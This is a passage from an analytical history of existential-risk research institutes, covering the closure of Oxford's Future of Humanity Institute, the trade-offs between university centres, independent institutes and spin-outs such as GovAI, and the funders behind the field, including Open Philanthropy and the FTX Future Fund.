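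It is less clear whether the controversy affected the final decision. Bostrom says the university told him, when he asked, that it had not, and Oxford has not contradicted him. But the controversy left the institute without its director for about seven months when it badly needed one. Bostrom could not contact his colleagues during the suspension, and the university did not answer staff who asked about the institute's future, because it regarded this as a matter for the director. Sandberg's history of the final years omits the episode entirely.

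### Closure

In the institute's last years, senior staff considered joining one of Oxford's colleges or leaving the university, and held talks about moving to the Faculty of Physics. Many of them were reluctant to give up the Oxford name. Ough reports that they suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the move to physics. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

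In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at the institute, learned in March 2024 that it was closing when a university IT worker came to ask for his computer. The institute shut on 16 April.

Oxford said publicly that it regularly reviews how it organises research and had decided after such a review to close the institute. It recognised the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field" and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. Bostrom says he was told privately that the university lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. His own account, carried in the Oxford Times, was that the faculty pressed the institute to conform and that it suffered a "death by bureaucracy".

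Both sides say that the administration could not cope with the institute, but they disagree about whether the institute was too demanding or the administration too rigid. Sandberg's remark about the faculty's limited capacity lends some support to the reason Oxford gave Bostrom.

Some outsiders sympathised with the university. A commenter in the same forum discussion argued that the institute had drifted from research into activism, citing its proposal for a national institute for biological security as an example. Another replied that social scientists write policy proposals all the time. Nothing in Oxford's statement indicates that the policy work was the problem.

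### The institute's own lessons

Sandberg gives first place to working on topics before they become fashionable and staying with them. The institute's early interest in AI is the obvious example in his favour. But its staff tried many topics over nineteen years, and it is easy in hindsight to pick out the ones that other people took up. The institute was just as patient with whole brain emulation, which remains a specialised interest. Sandberg also says that the institute was often one of several early groups, and that others sometimes did most of the work. His examples show that the approach can succeed, but not how often.

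He also concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions is worth more than a large sum. The early years support this, since restricted grants pulled a team of four away from the subject it was founded to study. The later years complicate it, because the Open Philanthropy grant was both large and unrestricted, and the institute still could not spend much of it. By then, the lack of permission to hire limited the institute more than its donors' terms did.

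Sandberg recommends hiring across disciplines and avoiding rules about credentials. The institute already believed in both but could not fully practise either, because Oxford controlled its appointments. A new group would therefore have to act on this advice when choosing its host. He also advises hiring administrators who understand the research and care about its purpose. The decline after Singh's departure fits that advice, but an institute that needs someone to work 22-hour days has too few administrators, however committed they are.

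His three admissions of failure are more convincing, partly because they do him and his colleagues no credit:

- The institute did not put enough effort into university politics and social ties to build a stable relationship with the faculty.
- Its members several times made "serious missteps" in messages to other parts of the university, because they misjudged how people would receive them.
- It kept the informal structure of its early days for too long as it grew.

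Cotton-Barratt's letter supports Sandberg's first and third admissions, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism supports the first. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar who became a critic of the institute, also supported the first when she told Ough that Bostrom's stubbornness was good in a philosopher but bad in the head of an institute that had to deal with politics. This criticism of the institute's management therefore comes from people who disagree about the value of its research. The second admission, of missteps in communication, is harder to assess because Sandberg gives no examples.

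### Did shielding the researchers cause the rupture?

Sandberg advises anyone who wants to start a similar institute to create a "protective bubble" that keeps the university's bureaucracy away from the researchers, but in the same item of his list he warns against ignoring institutional politics. Further down, he includes organisational politics among the things the institute chose to play down.

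The bubble probably did harm. Academics get to know each other by teaching the same students and sitting on the same committees. Researchers who did neither, and who no longer needed to publish in the faculty's journals, had few chances to make friends there. An Oxford academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers did not seem to have "much regard" for the institute. Bostrom also stayed inside the bubble. Singh said she knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years, and by all accounts he spent little time on relations with the faculty. He left that to administrators, who lacked a director's authority.

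However, the institute shielded its researchers from the beginning, and the arrangement lasted about fifteen years before the freeze. In the early years it had some protection because it was small, its grant work looked familiar to philosophers, and it shared a building and several interests with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, an established Oxford group. By 2019 it had ten times as many staff, most of them from outside philosophy. A philosophy faculty might have struggled to host such a group even if the institute's director had attended every meeting. It is also unclear whether more courtesy would have reduced the 308 emails.

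The faculty does not seem to have objected to the subject. When Bostrom's institute closed, the same faculty still housed the Global Priorities Institute, which studies related questions and has close ties to effective altruism. Ough calls the Global Priorities Institute less zany and "more academically legible". Within four months of the closure, Oxford also announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the faculty, promising "big-picture thinking" about the future of AI. These comparisons suggest that how Bostrom's institute behaved, or its size, mattered more than what it studied, but they cannot separate the effect of its behavior from that of its size.

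Excusing the director from teaching and paperwork probably did more damage than excusing the researchers, because the institute was growing and every new appointment depended on the faculty's goodwill. Senior staff discussed having Bostrom direct the research while a chief executive ran everything else, which would have kept the benefit and reduced the damage. By then the freeze was already in force, and they never carried out the plan.

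## Choosing a form: university centres, independent institutes and spin-outs

The Future of Humanity Institute had Oxford University's name but needed a faculty's consent to hire. Founders of later groups had to decide how closely to tie themselves to a university. Some still joined one, and others set up independent charities. The institute's largest team started inside Oxford and then left.

### The Cambridge centre

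The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) grew out of a taxi ride in Copenhagen in 2011. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, the philosopher Huw Price shared the taxi to a conference dinner with Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer and co-founder of Skype. They took the idea of a research centre to Martin Rees, and the three founded CSER in 2012. CSER (2021) counts from the taxi ride, so it held its tenth-anniversary panel in 2021.

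CSER's *About us* quotes its founders as wanting to steer "a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources", and some of its reputation, towards keeping humanity alive. They were well placed to ask the university for this, since Price held the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy and Rees was the Astronomer Royal. Stephen Hawking joined their advisory panel.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the administrator of Bostrom's institute in Oxford, did much of the work of setting up the Cambridge centre and became its first executive director. According to Sandberg, he could work on the bus between the two cities. The new centre gained someone who had already seen how a university handles an unusual research group, but both institutes now depended on the same person.

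CSER's first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, about three years after it was founded. Its distinguished founders evidently gained support at Cambridge much faster than they could hire staff. The centre then grew quickly to a full-time team of fourteen. It has run more than thirty workshops, on subjects such as gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population) and the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2016 it launched a sister body, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with £10 million over ten years.

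The Oxford institute belonged to a single faculty, philosophy. Since 2023 CSER has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which spans the arts and sciences and also houses the Leverhulme centre and a centre for "human-inspired" AI. An interdisciplinary host has less reason than a philosophy faculty to question whether research on volcanoes falls within its remit. That may protect CSER from being closed as the Oxford institute was, although its smaller size may matter as much.

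The centre drew on the range of people around it. Contributors to a book from its Science of Global Risk programme include engineers, life scientists, economists, lawyers, volcanologists and NASA's Planetary Defense Officer, according to an *Afterword* (2023) by SJ Beard, who works at the centre. Many of the chapters began at a conference the programme held in 2020.

Research funding at CSER was often tied to a project. For example, CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* announced that John Burden would start in July 2020 as a postdoctoral researcher on a grant called Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and their Associated Risks. Such a post usually lasts as long as its grant. But Cambridge has also created at least one post of a more ordinary academic kind, since *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, from the university's Centre for Science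 and Policy, lists an assistant professor in global risk and resilience among the members.

In the summer of 2026, CSER's parent, the Institute for Technology and Humanity, was running master's and doctoral programmes, and it posted news of new projects in June and July. The Leverhulme centre's ten years of funding end in 2026, so its next source of money will be a fair test of how firmly Cambridge has adopted the subject.

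### A more conventional institute at Oxford

The Global Priorities Institute opened at Oxford in January 2018, in the same faculty as Bostrom's institute, with the philosopher Hilary Greaves as its founding director. Its researchers studied how someone with limited resources can do the most good, and their early work concentrated on longtermism. The founders wanted philosophers and economists at other universities to take up these questions, so they worked in a way those academics respect, writing papers, posting them as drafts and submitting them to journals.

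Greaves (2020) described this pace in *Global Priorities Institute Annual Report 2020*. The institute began the academic year with 11 working papers on its website. By September 2020, journals had accepted four papers and asked for revisions to two more, and another four were under review. Four new postdoctoral researchers were about to join, nearly doubling the research team, which implies a total of eight or nine. Working this way may be the only way to change what philosophers teach and argue about, but it is too slow for a group that wants to warn a government about next winter.

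The institute's money came mainly from Open Philanthropy, which initially gave it £2.4 million over five years, according to the funder's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support*. EA Forum's wiki entry *Global Priorities Institute* also lists a £2 million commitment from two private donors. Greaves reported a further £2.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2019–20 and £0.6 million from others. In February 2023, Open Philanthropy gave £2.07 million for operating costs. According to Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (2023)*, this grant went through the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity in the effective altruism movement, rather than through the university. The three Open Philanthropy grants total about £7 million, roughly half of what it gave Bostrom's institute in 2018 alone.

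Being conventional helped the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford for a while. In 2021, while Bostrom's institute was under a hiring freeze, the same faculty advertised a four-year research fellowship at the Global Priorities Institute, with a salary of £42,149 to £50,296 a year (*Senior Research Fellow in Philosophy*, 2021). The university form also made it easier to recruit a director. Few professors would give up a permanent job to run an institute on five-year grants, but they can take leave from their own university to do it. Eva Vivalt, who succeeded Greaves, explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto and would go back in the autumn to teach.

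The Global Priorities Institute nevertheless closed at the end of July 2025, about fifteen months after Bostrom's institute. The 2025 *Trustees' Report* of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), the charity that shared offices with both at Trajan House, confirms that neither still operates. The Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI* gives no reason for the closure. It lists 20 academic workshops, a summer fellowship, and a predoctoral programme in economics whose alumni went on to Stanford, MIT, the London School of Economics and about ten other places. These alumni may be the institute's most durable result, because they now hold places in ordinary departments that do not depend on it.

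This complicates the lesson many people drew from the closure of Bostrom's institute. The Global Priorities Institute published in the right journals and got on with its faculty well enough to keep hiring, but it closed after seven and a half years. Good relations with the host university may be necessary, but they did not keep the institute open, and it is not clear from the public account whether it closed because of money, leadership or the university.

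### Institutes without a campus

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett chose a cheaper form when they founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011. It is a small think tank with no campus, and its people work from wherever they live. The founders didn't have to persuade a faculty that the subject was respectable or ask anyone to move to Oxford.

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which David Denkenberger co-founded in 2017, works in a similar way on a narrower problem. It studies how to feed everyone if harvests fail after a nuclear war or a super-eruption, using seaweed, cold-tolerant crops or protein from microbes grown on natural gas. Sandberg joined its board, which gave the Oxford institute a link to ALLFED without having to host it.

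These two small organisations have published a great deal. Jehn and colleagues found that Baum and Denkenberger had published more documents on catastrophic and existential risk than anyone else, and that the most productive authors mostly belonged to these two organisations, to CSER or to the former Oxford institute. Two of Jehn's co-authors, Lalitha Sundaram and Luke Kemp, have worked at CSER, but the count comes from an open database, so anyone can repeat it.

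ALLFED in particular shows what a few people can do with a neglected question. Work on global resilience and food security appeared as a distinct cluster in the literature only in 2015. Its researchers took their subject directly from the field's founding texts, whereas most researchers in neighbouring fields bring in catastrophic risk as a point for discussion. A small group has written most of the cluster's work. This is efficient but fragile, because most of the output could stop if two or three people left, while a university department that loses a prolific professor can advertise the post.

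Counting documents also makes this form look slightly better than it should. Jehn and colleagues warn that the most prolific authors are not necessarily the most influential. The most cited works are Bostrom's, the 2008 book he edited with Cirkovic, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. All except Bostrom's 2002 paper appeared while their author, or one of the editors in the case of the 2008 book, was at Oxford. Some of their citations reflect the quality of the work and some must reflect the Oxford affiliation, but citation counts cannot separate the two.

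### Campaigning and giving grants

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014 by the physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and others, instead organises conferences, campaigns, and funds other people's research. Its conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar in California in 2017 brought together AI researchers and people who worried about AI. Its first round of grants in 2015 gave $1.8 million to researchers at the Oxford institute, according to Sandberg.

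An independent institute does not need its own laboratory or the right to award degrees. It can support a researcher who already has a university post, while the university provides the office, students and library. It can also take a public position as soon as its board agrees on one, which no university centre could do in its university's name.

Because the Future of Life Institute also campaigns, other people judge its research by its politics. In 2023 it published an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Readers who disagreed with the letter had a reason to distrust any study that carried the institute's name. Paying independent academics to do the research avoids some of this distrust, but only if the funder leaves them free to reach results it doesn't like.

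Jaan Tallinn helped to found both the Future of Life Institute and CSER. As a donor, he could support long-term research at CSER in Cambridge and public campaigning by the Institute, without either organisation having to do both.

### The team that left Oxford

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. The political scientist Allan Dafoe started a Governance of AI Program at Oxford in 2017. GovAI names that programme and an earlier group at Yale as its predecessors, and dates its own founding to 2018. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives an earlier founding date, "ten years ago".

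GovAI became independent in June 2021, and accounts of why differ. Sandberg wrote that the team left to escape restrictions that the philosophy faculty had imposed. GovAI said in its announcement at the time that the AI company DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior role, and that the university had told him he could not hold both appointments. The two explanations are compatible, because a rule against dual appointments is one of the restrictions a university can impose, and the hiring freeze had already been in force for months. GovAI also had good reason to be tactful about Oxford, where it still had friends, while Sandberg was writing after the university had closed his institute.

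Leaving took up much of 2021. GovAI called managing the change its "key priority" for the year and credited its heads of policy, strategy and operations with several months of hard work on it. Ben Garfinkel, who had been with the group for five years, became acting director. Dafoe became president and joined a new advisory board, along with Toby Ord and three others. So the organisation kept its staff, its publications and most of its contacts when it became independent, while a new charity would have had to build these from nothing.

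When GovAI relaunched as a nonprofit, it said the "greater flexibility" of that form would let it do more field-building. It could also now have a president who worked at an AI company. Oxford had refused to allow this, which was inconvenient but avoided an obvious conflict of interest for a group that advises on how to regulate such companies. After leaving Oxford, GovAI had to write its own conflict-of-interest rules, and readers had to decide whether to trust them.

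GovAI's early funding was also concentrated. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, Open Philanthropy had given it nearly $3 million, almost four-fifths of the total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had contributed a little more than $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds about $170,000. After leaving a university that could veto its appointments, GovAI relied on a funder whose withdrawal could end most of them.

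So far that has worked out well. GovAI called 2025 its most productive year for research and reported that alumni of its programmes had gone to Google DeepMind, the United States Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. At the start of 2026 it planned a larger presence in Washington. These are its own reports to supporters, and the subject became fashionable during the same years, so the organisational form does not explain all of this success. But it probably made the Washington expansion easier, since the philosophy faculty would have been unlikely to approve an office there.

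GovAI also kept some ties to Oxford. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists Robert Trager in its acknowledgements as GovAI's lead on international governance, co-director of an AI governance initiative at the Oxford Martin School, and a fellow of Oxford's school of government. Oxford had ruled out a dual appointment for Dafoe with an AI company, but it evidently did not object to Trager holding one with a research nonprofit.

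### Starting outside the United States and Britain

All the organisations above have their roots in the United States or Britain. Authors in these two countries write around 60% of the literature that Jehn and colleagues examined, with substantial contributions from Germany, Australia and Canada and very little from outside the rich countries of the OECD. Jehn and colleagues link this pattern directly to the field's few specialised centres, which make it easy for researchers to gather but hard for anyone living far away to enter the field.

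A few groups have tried to change this since about 2020. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance based itself in Geneva, near the United Nations bodies it wanted to advise. The ILINA Program in Nairobi supports African researchers who work on AI and catastrophic risk. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales was set up to do research and advise governments in the Spanish-speaking world.

None of them joined an existing centre for the subject, because there was none nearby. Founders in this position have fewer forms to choose from than it might seem from Cambridge. They can open an independent body and look for donors, most of whom are abroad, or they can persuade a local university to host them, though it has no experience of the field and perhaps nobody able to judge work in it. A remote institute such as Baum's lets researchers take part without getting a visa or moving to Oxford. But a researcher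 in Nairobi who joins one still misses the chance meetings in corridors that members of the Oxford institute valued, and an institute run from the United States doesn't give Kenyan officials a local contact.

Geneva is the exception because the host there is a cluster of international organisations. Being close to them gives a small policy group an advantage that neither Oxford nor Cambridge can offer.

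### How the forms compare

The ratings below are judgements from a few cases, most of them described by the organisations themselves.

| Form | Prestige | Freedom to hire | Stability of money | Access to students | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University centre | High from the first day | Low; the host approves posts and sets pay | Fair; the host can attract long academic grants but can also close the centre | Good | Slow |
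| Independent institute | Low until its publications earn it | High, in any country where it can pay people | Weak; often a few donors | Poor, apart from interns and volunteers | Fast |
| Advocacy and grant-making body | Depends on who signs its letters and takes its grants | High | Weak, unless it builds a reserve | Indirect, through the people it funds | Fast |
| Spin-out | Keeps some of the university's | High | Weak at first | Fair, through fellowships and shared staff | Slow while it separates, then fast |

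Organisations of the same form can take very different amounts of time to get started. The Global Priorities Institute and CSER were both university centres with eminent founders. The Global Priorities Institute opened in early 2018 and had its first postdoctoral researchers by the end of that year, while CSER took three years. Much of the difference is probably due to the five-year grant that the Global Priorities Institute had already agreed when it started.

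Of the three forms, university centres do worst on stability. A centre can close even at a university eight centuries old, though outsiders tend to assume it is safe there. Both of the Oxford institutes discussed here no longer exist, while GovAI, which left the university, is growing.

### A team of five decides

Suppose five researchers in Britain have been promised three years of funding and must choose between joining a university and setting up their own charity. The middle of the pay range in the 2021 Oxford advertisement is about £46,200, so five salaries come to £231,000 a year. Pay has risen since, but that affects both options alike. If employer's taxes and pensions add a quarter, the total is about £289,000 a year.

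On their own, they also need someone to run payroll, contracts and accounts. The estimate includes one operations manager on the same pay, at £58,000 with taxes and pension, and £30,000 for an office, an accountant and insurance. A university provides these services and charges an overhead, a percentage on top of the direct costs. Overhead rates differ between universities and funders, so the table uses a low rate and a high one.

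| Yearly cost | Own charity | University, 15% overhead | University, 50% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five researchers | £289,000 | £289,000 | £289,000 |
| Operations manager | £58,000 | none | none |
| Office, accounts, insurance | £30,000 | none | none |
| Overhead | none | £43,000 | £144,000 |
| Total | £377,000 | £332,000 | £433,000 |

The charity's extra costs are £88,000, or 30% of the cost of the researchers. On these assumptions, the university is cheaper only if it charges less than 30%.

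The Oxford institute's experience suggests that this comparison understates the cost of being in a university. The institute employed its own operations staff, who worked punishing hours, in addition to any support the faculty provided. If our team also has to hire an operations manager inside the university, it will pay £347,000 before overhead, and the university will be cheaper only if its overhead rate is below about 9%.

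Recruitment, however, favours universities. Some good researchers will accept a modest salary for a Cambridge or Oxford post that leads to an academic career, but will want more from a little-known charity. If the charity has to pay its five researchers 20% more, its yearly cost rises to about £435,000, which removes its cost advantage even over a university that charges 50%.

The sums are therefore close enough that money shouldn't settle the choice, but time might. If a university takes a year to make the first appointments (the Global Priorities Institute took nearly that long), a third of a three-year grant period has gone before the work starts. A new charity must register, open a bank account and find trustees, and GovAI spent several months on its separation even with experienced staff. But an existing team of five can do research while they wait for the paperwork, if somebody can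 pay them.

Founders should choose a form according to what they plan to produce. Philosophers who want other philosophers to take up their questions need journals, seminars and doctoral students, so they should accept a university's pace. Before they sign, they should ask who can freeze their hiring and what happens to their staff if the university withdraws its support. A team that wants to advise ministries or hire software engineers at short notice would do better to set up a charity and have one or two members keep a part-time university post, as Trager does. If it has funding for only three years, it should start looking for a second donor in the first year.

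## Raising money, and depending on a few funders

Groups that study catastrophic risk have usually depended on one or two large donors at a time. The Future of Humanity Institute is the easiest case to examine because Sandberg lists its main sources of income up to 2016.

| Source | Period | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford's Martin School | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million | Starting and running the institute |
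| Martin School, technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million | Research on long-range technological change |
| Amlin, the reinsurer | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million | Joint research on risk models in insurance |
| Private donors | Up to 2016 | About £1 million | Mostly general; £225,000 topped up the technology programme |
| Total | | About £4.4 million | |

That is about £400,000 a year over eleven years. In 2018 Open Philanthropy granted £13.3 million, three times the eleven-year total, but much of it went unspent because Oxford limited hiring.

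The comparison leaves out two research awards. One was the $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round, which Elon Musk largely paid for. The other was €2 million from the European Research Council for a project on making decisions under radical uncertainty. Together they were worth very roughly £2.7 million at the exchange rates of the time. Adding them brings the earlier total to about £7 million, and the 2018 grant was still nearly twice that.

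The institute had a dominant funder long before Open Philanthropy arrived. By Sandberg's count, the Martin School supplied 60% of the institute's income between 2005 and 2016. Open Philanthropy also gave £1.6 million in 2017, and its two grants make up 68% to 77% of all the money described here, depending on whether the two research awards are counted. So the institute's dependence on one source rose much less than the amount of money did. The terms of the funding changed more than this dependence did, because Open Philanthropy let the institute decide what to study, whereas Amlin wanted an answer to a question about insurance and the technology programme had its own mission.

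### How Open Philanthropy chose the subject

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, a foundation. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, started Good Ventures in 2011. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, the couple have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own. Open Philanthropy's staff find and investigate the grants.

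Those staff came to catastrophic risk by comparing many possible causes on effective altruism's three criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (2014) concluded that these risks did well on the first two but relatively poorly on tractability. They did poorly there because a funder can't easily show that a grant has made a catastrophe less likely. The staff also thought most natural catastrophes were quite unlikely, which was a reason to favour work on man-made ones.

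Open Philanthropy's top goal for 2014 was to commit substantial money to a few causes for several years, though it warned that it might well miss this goal. The staff wanted to commit early because they expected to learn how to find good grants by making some. At the end of January 2015, a little less than a month behind schedule, Open Philanthropy was moving most of its effort from studying causes to looking for people to hire and projects to fund. Biosecurity and advanced AI became its two main priorities among catastrophic risks.

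Open Philanthropy's grants grew quickly. Its first large AI grant, in 2015, added about $1.2 million to the same Future of Life Institute round that paid the Oxford researchers. In 2017 it committed $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, and $16 million to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start a centre on security and emerging technology at Georgetown University.

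Coefficient Giving also made some very small bets, including a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, now a large training programme for AI safety researchers. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, uses this example in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) to argue that the benefits of early bets compound. He was describing successes, so the example doesn't show how many similar grants failed.

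### Lessons from older fields

By 2016 Open Philanthropy was trying to help a field grow, and one of its researchers looked for precedents. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) chose cases that resembled AI risk research at the time and had useful written histories. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the others more quickly.

He mainly concluded that funders have already tried most of the obvious methods, and that these often work. To build an academic field, they pay for workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres. He also found that fields vary widely in who pays for them, how actively the funders direct the work, and how much of the growth comes from outside events.

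Bioethics shows both points. American doctors had long been the presumed authorities on medical ethics, but their professional association left each doctor to interpret its principles alone. From the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment raised questions that most doctors did not want to spend time on, so theologians and philosophers took them up. The Rockefeller Foundation and a federal agency, the National Endowment for the Humanities, helped pay for the Hastings Center, the first major institute in the field. The Kennedy Foundation paid for the second in 1971, and within three years that institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students.

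In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools required one, and scholars at the Kennedy Institute had written the textbook that the new courses needed.

Muehlhauser thinks the funders of bioethics did the obvious things and then "got lucky", because courts and government commissions needed experts just when the bioethicists were ready to advise them. The historian Robert Baker, whom he quotes, contrasts this with Europe, where medical associations had kept their authority over ethics and bioethicists had much less influence, remaining second-tier advisers.

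Advocates of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology courted the public before they had done much technical work, and they disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields. Muehlhauser thinks the hostility that followed may have stunted both fields. Existential risk research had early ties to nanotechnology, since Bostrom first presented his paper on existential risk at a meeting of nanotechnology advocates.

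In one of Muehlhauser's political case studies, a few wealthy donors backed neoliberal economics for decades, and it came to dominate policy. In another, a small group of donors to the conservative legal movement criticised their joint strategy, changed it and succeeded. He also covers environmentalism and animal advocacy, which grew mostly on money from many small donors. Muehlhauser warns that the neoliberal model may not transfer, because those ideas happened to benefit rich people and large companies. The main beneficiaries of preventing a catastrophe include people not yet born, who can't donate.

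He did not choose these cases at random, and fields that failed early are less likely to have had their histories written. The cases can therefore show that workshops and professorships sometimes build a field, but not how often the same spending fails. Open Philanthropy also commissioned studies from outside historians, and Coefficient Giving's *History of Philanthropy* lists one by Paul Rubinson on the Pugwash conferences.

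### Other donors, private and public

Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded both the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute, has been the field's other steady private donor. Since 2019 he has given largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises how grants are chosen but has no endowment. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a grant-making platform, puts the fund's annual totals at $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. The total rose to $64 million in 2026 because Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder.

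The fund allocates grants through the S-process, in which several part-time recommenders each state how valuable the first dollars to an applicant would be and how fast that value falls as the grant grows. Software uses these answers to calculate how each recommender would spend a share of the money, and the funder decides how much weight to give each person. The method favours projects that one person loves over projects that everyone mildly likes. For example, if six recommenders each control $1 million, a project that only one of them supports can still get a grant, while a majority vote would reject it. About 40 other people each have a budget of $400,000 to $500,000 from which they can approve faster "speculation grants".

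The largest single gift came in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute a holding of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu. The institute valued the gift at about $665 million, three times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund has ever organised. The money came without conditions and made the institute independent of other donors. Not much of it now reaches other organisations as grants. Manifund counts eight grants for 2025, worth $7.08 million in total, or about 1% of the original gift, though the institute also pays for its own campaigns and staff.

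Some donors came from outside effective altruism and chose different topics. The Swedish investor László Szombatfalvy founded the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm in 2012. It announced a $5 million competition for better ways to govern global risks, and three winners shared $1.8 million in 2018. Its annual reports treat AI as one danger among many. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* (Benedict, Heymann and colleagues, 2022) covers ten risks, including ecological collapse, asteroids and the size of the world's population. Its contributors include NASA's planetary defence officer and a former UN disarmament chief.

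Jeff Skoll, the first president of eBay, started the Skoll Global Threats Fund in 2009 with $100 million. It worked on climate change, water, pandemics, nuclear proliferation and conflict in the Middle East. Its staff could work on all of these without taking a view on human extinction. Skoll closed the fund at the end of 2017, and its pandemic team continued as a separate organisation.

Public research councils have paid for little of the field's core work. The European Research Council's grant to the Oxford institute was unusual, and it supported a project on uncertainty rather than the institute as a whole. Governments have become more willing to pay now that AI safety is a recognised subject. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which has a fund of more than £27 million to which companies and foundations also contribute. In the United States, two federal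 agencies offer universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

### The FTX Future Fund

On 28 February 2022 the new FTX Future Fund announced that it would give away at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. Its money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Nick Beckstead, formerly of Open Philanthropy, ran the fund with a small team, and the philosopher William MacAskill advised them. They wanted to improve the long-term future, and their interests included AI, biological risk, relations between great powers and the governance of space.

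The team tried three ways of giving money away at once. By the end of June 2022 it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million:

- An open call drew more than 1,700 applications, and the fund accepted 69 of them, worth about $26 million.
- More than 100 "regrantors", outsiders who each had a budget to recommend grants from, produced 168 awards worth about $31 million.
- The staff found another 25 grants themselves, worth about $73 million.

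The 25 staff grants were worth more than the other 237 awards combined. The fund let many people make grant decisions but left the largest ones to a few. By September, the fund had committed about $160 million.

FTX failed in the second week of November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw their deposits and it could not pay them. Bankman-Fried's trading firm had been using the money. On 10 November the whole Future Fund team resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and in November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The team left without publishing how much of the $160 million had reached its recipients.

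Groups that had already received their money risked having to return it. Under American bankruptcy law, administrators can reclaim payments that an insolvent company made in the two years before it failed, if the company got nothing of similar value in return. A donation closely fits that description. Suppose a group received $600,000 at the start of June 2022 and spent $50,000 a month on salaries. By the time FTX failed, it would have had about $330,000 left, but it might have had to return all $600,000.

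FTX's administrators pursued groups that had received its money. Effective Ventures, the charity group that later handled a grant for the Global Priorities Institute, agreed in December 2023 to pay back about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The administrators also sought records of $6.5 million in payments from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, and tried to recover nearly $5 million from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong.

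Open Philanthropy became more important after the Future Fund collapsed, but it had less to give because the technology shares behind its donors' fortunes had fallen sharply that year. It paused most new funding commitments for work on the long-term future while it reconsidered its standards, and invited applications from groups that the Future Fund had left without money. Researchers who had seen the Future Fund as a fallback if Open Philanthropy turned them down now had to apply to Open Philanthropy.

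The effect on total funding is harder to see. Jacco (2025), in *Historical EA funding data*, first found a steady decline in effective altruist grants after 2022, then added more funders and withdrew that conclusion. A reader who compared 2022 with 2024 in the original data found that grants had fallen by 13% for the long-term future and catastrophic risks, 23% for animal welfare and 9% for global health, so the loss of a fund that mainly supported long-term work can't explain all of these declines.

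### New money in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, partly to show that it now worked with many donors. It directed more than $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

In March 2026 Berger said that Coefficient's AI giving might not grow dramatically that year, because his staff might put more effort into creating organisations that could use funding later. By the autumn, Coefficient was allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks for 2026. Manifund reports that one grant, to an organisation called Resolution, was for $160 million, as much as the Future Fund had committed in total.

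Coefficient Giving is spending faster, according to its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), because it expects much more money from Good Ventures and other donors in the coming years and thinks rapid progress in AI makes early spending more valuable. It concedes that the expected money depends on the prices of "some extremely volatile assets" and may never arrive. It does not name the assets, but Berger had written in March that the AI boom seemed likely to produce a surge of philanthropy.

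Some of the new money comes from AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI and said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biological and cyber defences as well as the safety of AI models. By November it had not published a list of recipients or opened applications.

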